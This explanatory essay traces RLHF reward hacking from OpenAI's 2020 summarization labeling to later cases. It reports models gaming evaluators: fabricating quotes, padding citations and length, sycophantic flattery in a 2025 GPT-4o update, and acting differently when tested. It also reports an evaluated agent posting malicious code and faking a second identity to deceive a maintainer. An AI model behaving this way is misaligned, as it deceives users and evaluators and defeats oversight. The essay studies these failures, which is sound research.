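In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the labeling. They described the earlier failure as a mismatch between the quality the researchers wanted and what the labelers judged. They again trained a reward model on human choices and a policy on the reward model's scores, but they changed almost everything about how they collected the labels.

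### The new labeling procedure

OpenAI switched from collecting labels online to collecting them in batches. The researchers sent labelers a large set of summary pairs, retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, and drew summaries from the newer policies for later batches. Labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four and rated their confidence on a nine-point scale.

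OpenAI hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling firms, Scale AI and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training. For some of the training comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the weakest. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room or at office hours, and researchers occasionally discussed disagreements with them by video call.

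OpenAI paid labelers by the hour, which removed much of the financial reason to hurry. Some time pressure remained, because new labelers had to meet a minimum speed. The new instructions gave the most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, ahead of clarity and accuracy, so a copied sentence that was true but beside the point would do badly.

Before comparing summaries, labelers read each one without the post and wrote down what it seemed to say, which OpenAI called a "naive interpretation". This was the most direct obstacle to a copying check, because a labeler who can't see the post can't check whether a sentence comes from it. The exercise also exposes summaries that mislead by omission. One 2019 summary copied only a Reddit user's praise for the early seasons of a television series. A labeler would have written that the user recommends the show, then opened the post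 and found a long complaint about the ending. Labelers did see the post before choosing a summary, so they could still have looked for familiar wording, but by then they had already done much of the reading that the shortcut saves.

The labelers ended up agreeing with the researchers much more closely. On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, they agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, when people chose among four summaries, because guessing gives 25% agreement with four summaries and 50% with two. A rough adjustment is to rescale the rates so that guessing counts as 0% and perfect agreement as 100%. On that scale, agreement between researchers and labelers rose from 17% to 54% (or from 28%, if the 2019 paper's main text is right and its appendix wrong),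 while agreement among researchers barely changed, from 48% to 46%. Before this adjustment, researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons with each other, so much of their disagreement seems to have been about what a good summary is.

### Did the models stop copying?

Stiennon and colleagues measured copying with the word-pair comparison described earlier, which they call bigram overlap. They found the longest series of word pairs, or bigrams, that the summary shared with the post, allowing gaps, and divided its length by the number of bigrams in the summary. For example, "The dog slept all day" has four bigrams. If the post contains "the dog slept" and, later, "all day", three of the four match and the overlap is 75%.

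The table gives the overlap for models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI trained the supervised and RLHF models only on Reddit posts and tested them on news without further training.

| Model | Reddit posts (TL;DR) | News articles (CNN/Daily Mail) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, no summarization training | 66.7% | 76.3% |
| 1.3B supervised | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| 1.3B RLHF | 53.3% | 64.8% |
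| 6.7B, no summarization training | 61.4% | 76.2% |
| 6.7B supervised | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B RLHF | 46.0% | 51.2% |

RLHF no longer turned the models into copiers. It made the larger model copy slightly less and the smaller one slightly more, on both kinds of text. The smaller model is closer in size to the 2019 GPT-2 model.

None of these percentages can be compared with the 2019 counts of copied sentences. In 2019, a sentence with one word changed counted as new, but it keeps most of its bigrams, so a summary with no copied sentences can still share many bigrams with its source. The news reference summaries, for example, have an overlap of 36.8%, though only 3.3% of their sentences were copies by OpenAI's earlier count.

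The 2020 policies had better labels, but they also started from supervised models, which alone might have been enough to prevent most of the copying on Reddit. The combined model of 2019 also had a supervised start, and it copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit posts even though it learned from the old, hurried labels. OpenAI had also moved to larger models, filtered out poor reference summaries and cut the maximum summary length to 48 tokens. It did not train a model on the old kind of labels while keeping the other changes, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

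The reward models provide better evidence about the labels, because they were trained only to predict what labelers would choose. Stiennon and colleagues used them to compare reference summaries with the first three sentences of the post. The smaller reward model scored the reference higher 63% of the time and the larger one 56%, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred the copied sentences on 97% of posts. Some of that reversal must come from the filtering, since the new references contained fewer jokes and fragments. But a policy trained against these reward models would have gained little by just copying the opening of a post.

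### What the new labels left unfixed

The reward models were still biased towards length. To measure this, OpenAI had labelers edit summaries to improve them, then compared how often other labelers and the reward model preferred the edited version. When an edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model preferred it 89.2% of the time and labelers 88.6%. When an edit made it shorter, labelers still preferred it 76.2% of the time, but the reward model only 66.0%. (The paper's main text gives 76.4% and 62.6%.) The reward model exaggerated the labelers' preference for length, which may have been partly sensible, since a longer summary can cover more.

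The policies learned to write summaries near the upper length limit. Adjusting for length reduced how often labelers preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the reference summaries by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over its supervised counterpart.

The smaller reward model made a stranger mistake on posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. In 66% of cases, it preferred a reference summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, although the forum is not for advice. More than half of the dataset came from a single forum about relationships, where such a question would usually be appropriate. The larger reward model mostly avoided this mistake.

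The garbled gymnastics summary quoted earlier came from training too hard against a reward model. OpenAI varied the strength of the training by changing the KL penalty. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavy training the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. The paper includes samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model, compared with 14 and 18 for the final policies.

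When a reward model mispredicts what labelers prefer, researchers can find the errors by comparing its predictions with new labels. A shortcut that the labelers themselves take is harder to detect, because the model learns it too and its predictions match the new labels. To find the shortcut, researchers have to compare the labels with another standard, such as an answer key or the judgment of people with more time.

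The 2020 evaluation also shared a weakness with the 2019 one, because OpenAI again used its own labelers both to provide the training data and to judge the finished models. This gave the models an advantage over the Reddit users who wrote the reference summaries, since those users had never seen the labelers' instructions.

In the main evaluations, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another, so there is no sign of a habit that only the labelers shared. But OpenAI had trained these labelers to match the researchers and fired people who didn't, so a mistake that both groups made wouldn't show up in these figures.

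Labelers' explanations of their choices may also be weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI relied on them when it rechecked why labelers preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the reference summaries. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments on choice blindness, the tendency of people not to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for another. Annotators did not detect swapped preferences, so a labeler's sincere explanation of a choice might be made up afterwards. Reward models absorbed the errors from these swaps without any visible change in the usual metrics.

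### Citations as a sign of accuracy

Chatbots that search the web are the closest later parallel to the copying shortcut. A citation is a quick sign that a claim is accurate, much as a sentence recognized from the article was in 2019, and opening the cited page takes far longer than noticing the citation.

In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), users tended to prefer responses with more citations, and they seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The study collected 12,652 votes from a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and chose the better response. It fitted a Bradley–Terry model with added terms for features of the responses, where a positive coefficient means that responses with more of a feature tended to win. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. For about 800 conversations, the study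 also used a language model to sort citations by whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones.

These are correlations, and responses with many irrelevant citations may also have been more thorough in ways that users liked. Longer responses also did better, with a coefficient of 0.334. The researchers didn't train a model on the votes, so the study shows a weakness that training could exploit, but doesn't show a model exploiting it.

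Other judges did not show the same weakness. *SciArena* (2025) gathered votes on responses to questions about scientific literature and found a positive coefficient of 0.155 for supporting citations and a negative one for irrelevant citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of research questions preferred responses with fewer but more varied citations, and penalized mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. People evidently can judge citations by more than their number, but whether they do probably depends on who they are and what they are judging, as with the two groups of labelers at OpenAI.

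### Wrong answers that convinced evaluators

Copied sentences are usually true, but training on human approval might also make false answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers so they could compare approval with correctness.

In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models. One had learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote short programs and received a reward if they passed the two easiest available tests. The researchers chose that reward because people in a pilot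 study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators of the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. The table shows how much their approval rose, in percentage points, and their false positive rate (how often they accepted a wrong answer).

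| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the reading task, the trained model made up statistics and quotations, or picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%.

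As in 2019, the models won approval by passing the checks people had time to make. But these evaluators weren't careless. They earned more for correct judgments, used their full three minutes on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it. Few could read the whole passage in three minutes, so most had to rely on the model's argument. Paying by the hour or writing better instructions would not have solved this lack of time.

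But the training results are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they say they don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. If they are right about the bugs, the evaluators' mistakes were still real, but an ordinary RLHF setup might not have produced a model that caused them. The original study is therefore much better evidence that people under time pressure can miss errors than that standard training teaches models to exploit this.

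### The update that users liked

OpenAI had its own failure of this kind in a widely used product. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

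OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's review of the 2025 update before launch was circular in much the same way as the summarization experiments, because it relied partly on human approval to judge a model trained to win that approval. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on measures that included thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead because of the users' response. The researchers in 2019 had faced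 a similar conflict between the labelers' ratings and their own reading of the summaries, and had distrusted the ratings.

Unlike the labelers, though, users had not been hired to check accuracy or given instructions, and their thumbs-ups may have accurately reflected that they enjoyed a response. The mistake was to treat enjoyment as a measure of what was good for them. OpenAI already had a written standard against sycophancy. Its specification for model behavior has a whole section on avoiding it, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025). The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before launches and let testers' concerns block a release even when the ratings look good.

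### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2019 paper and led the team behind the 2020 one, returned to the subject in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He and Geoffrey Hinton argued there, in part, that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

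That would be a substantial change from the copying case. The 2019 policy had no information about the labelers beyond a score. Training made high-scoring habits more common, so the policy did not need to represent the labelers or their shortcuts. A model that can work out what a particular evaluator checks could behave well only where someone is checking, so good evaluations would be weak evidence about the rest of its behavior.

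Christiano's main example involved an agent based on Anthropic's Claude, which the UK government's AI Security Institute was evaluating. While trying to complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. Deceiving a person this way is far more serious than writing a lazy summary, but it isn't quite a case of gaming the grading, because the maintainer had no part in scoring the task.

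In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, under control.
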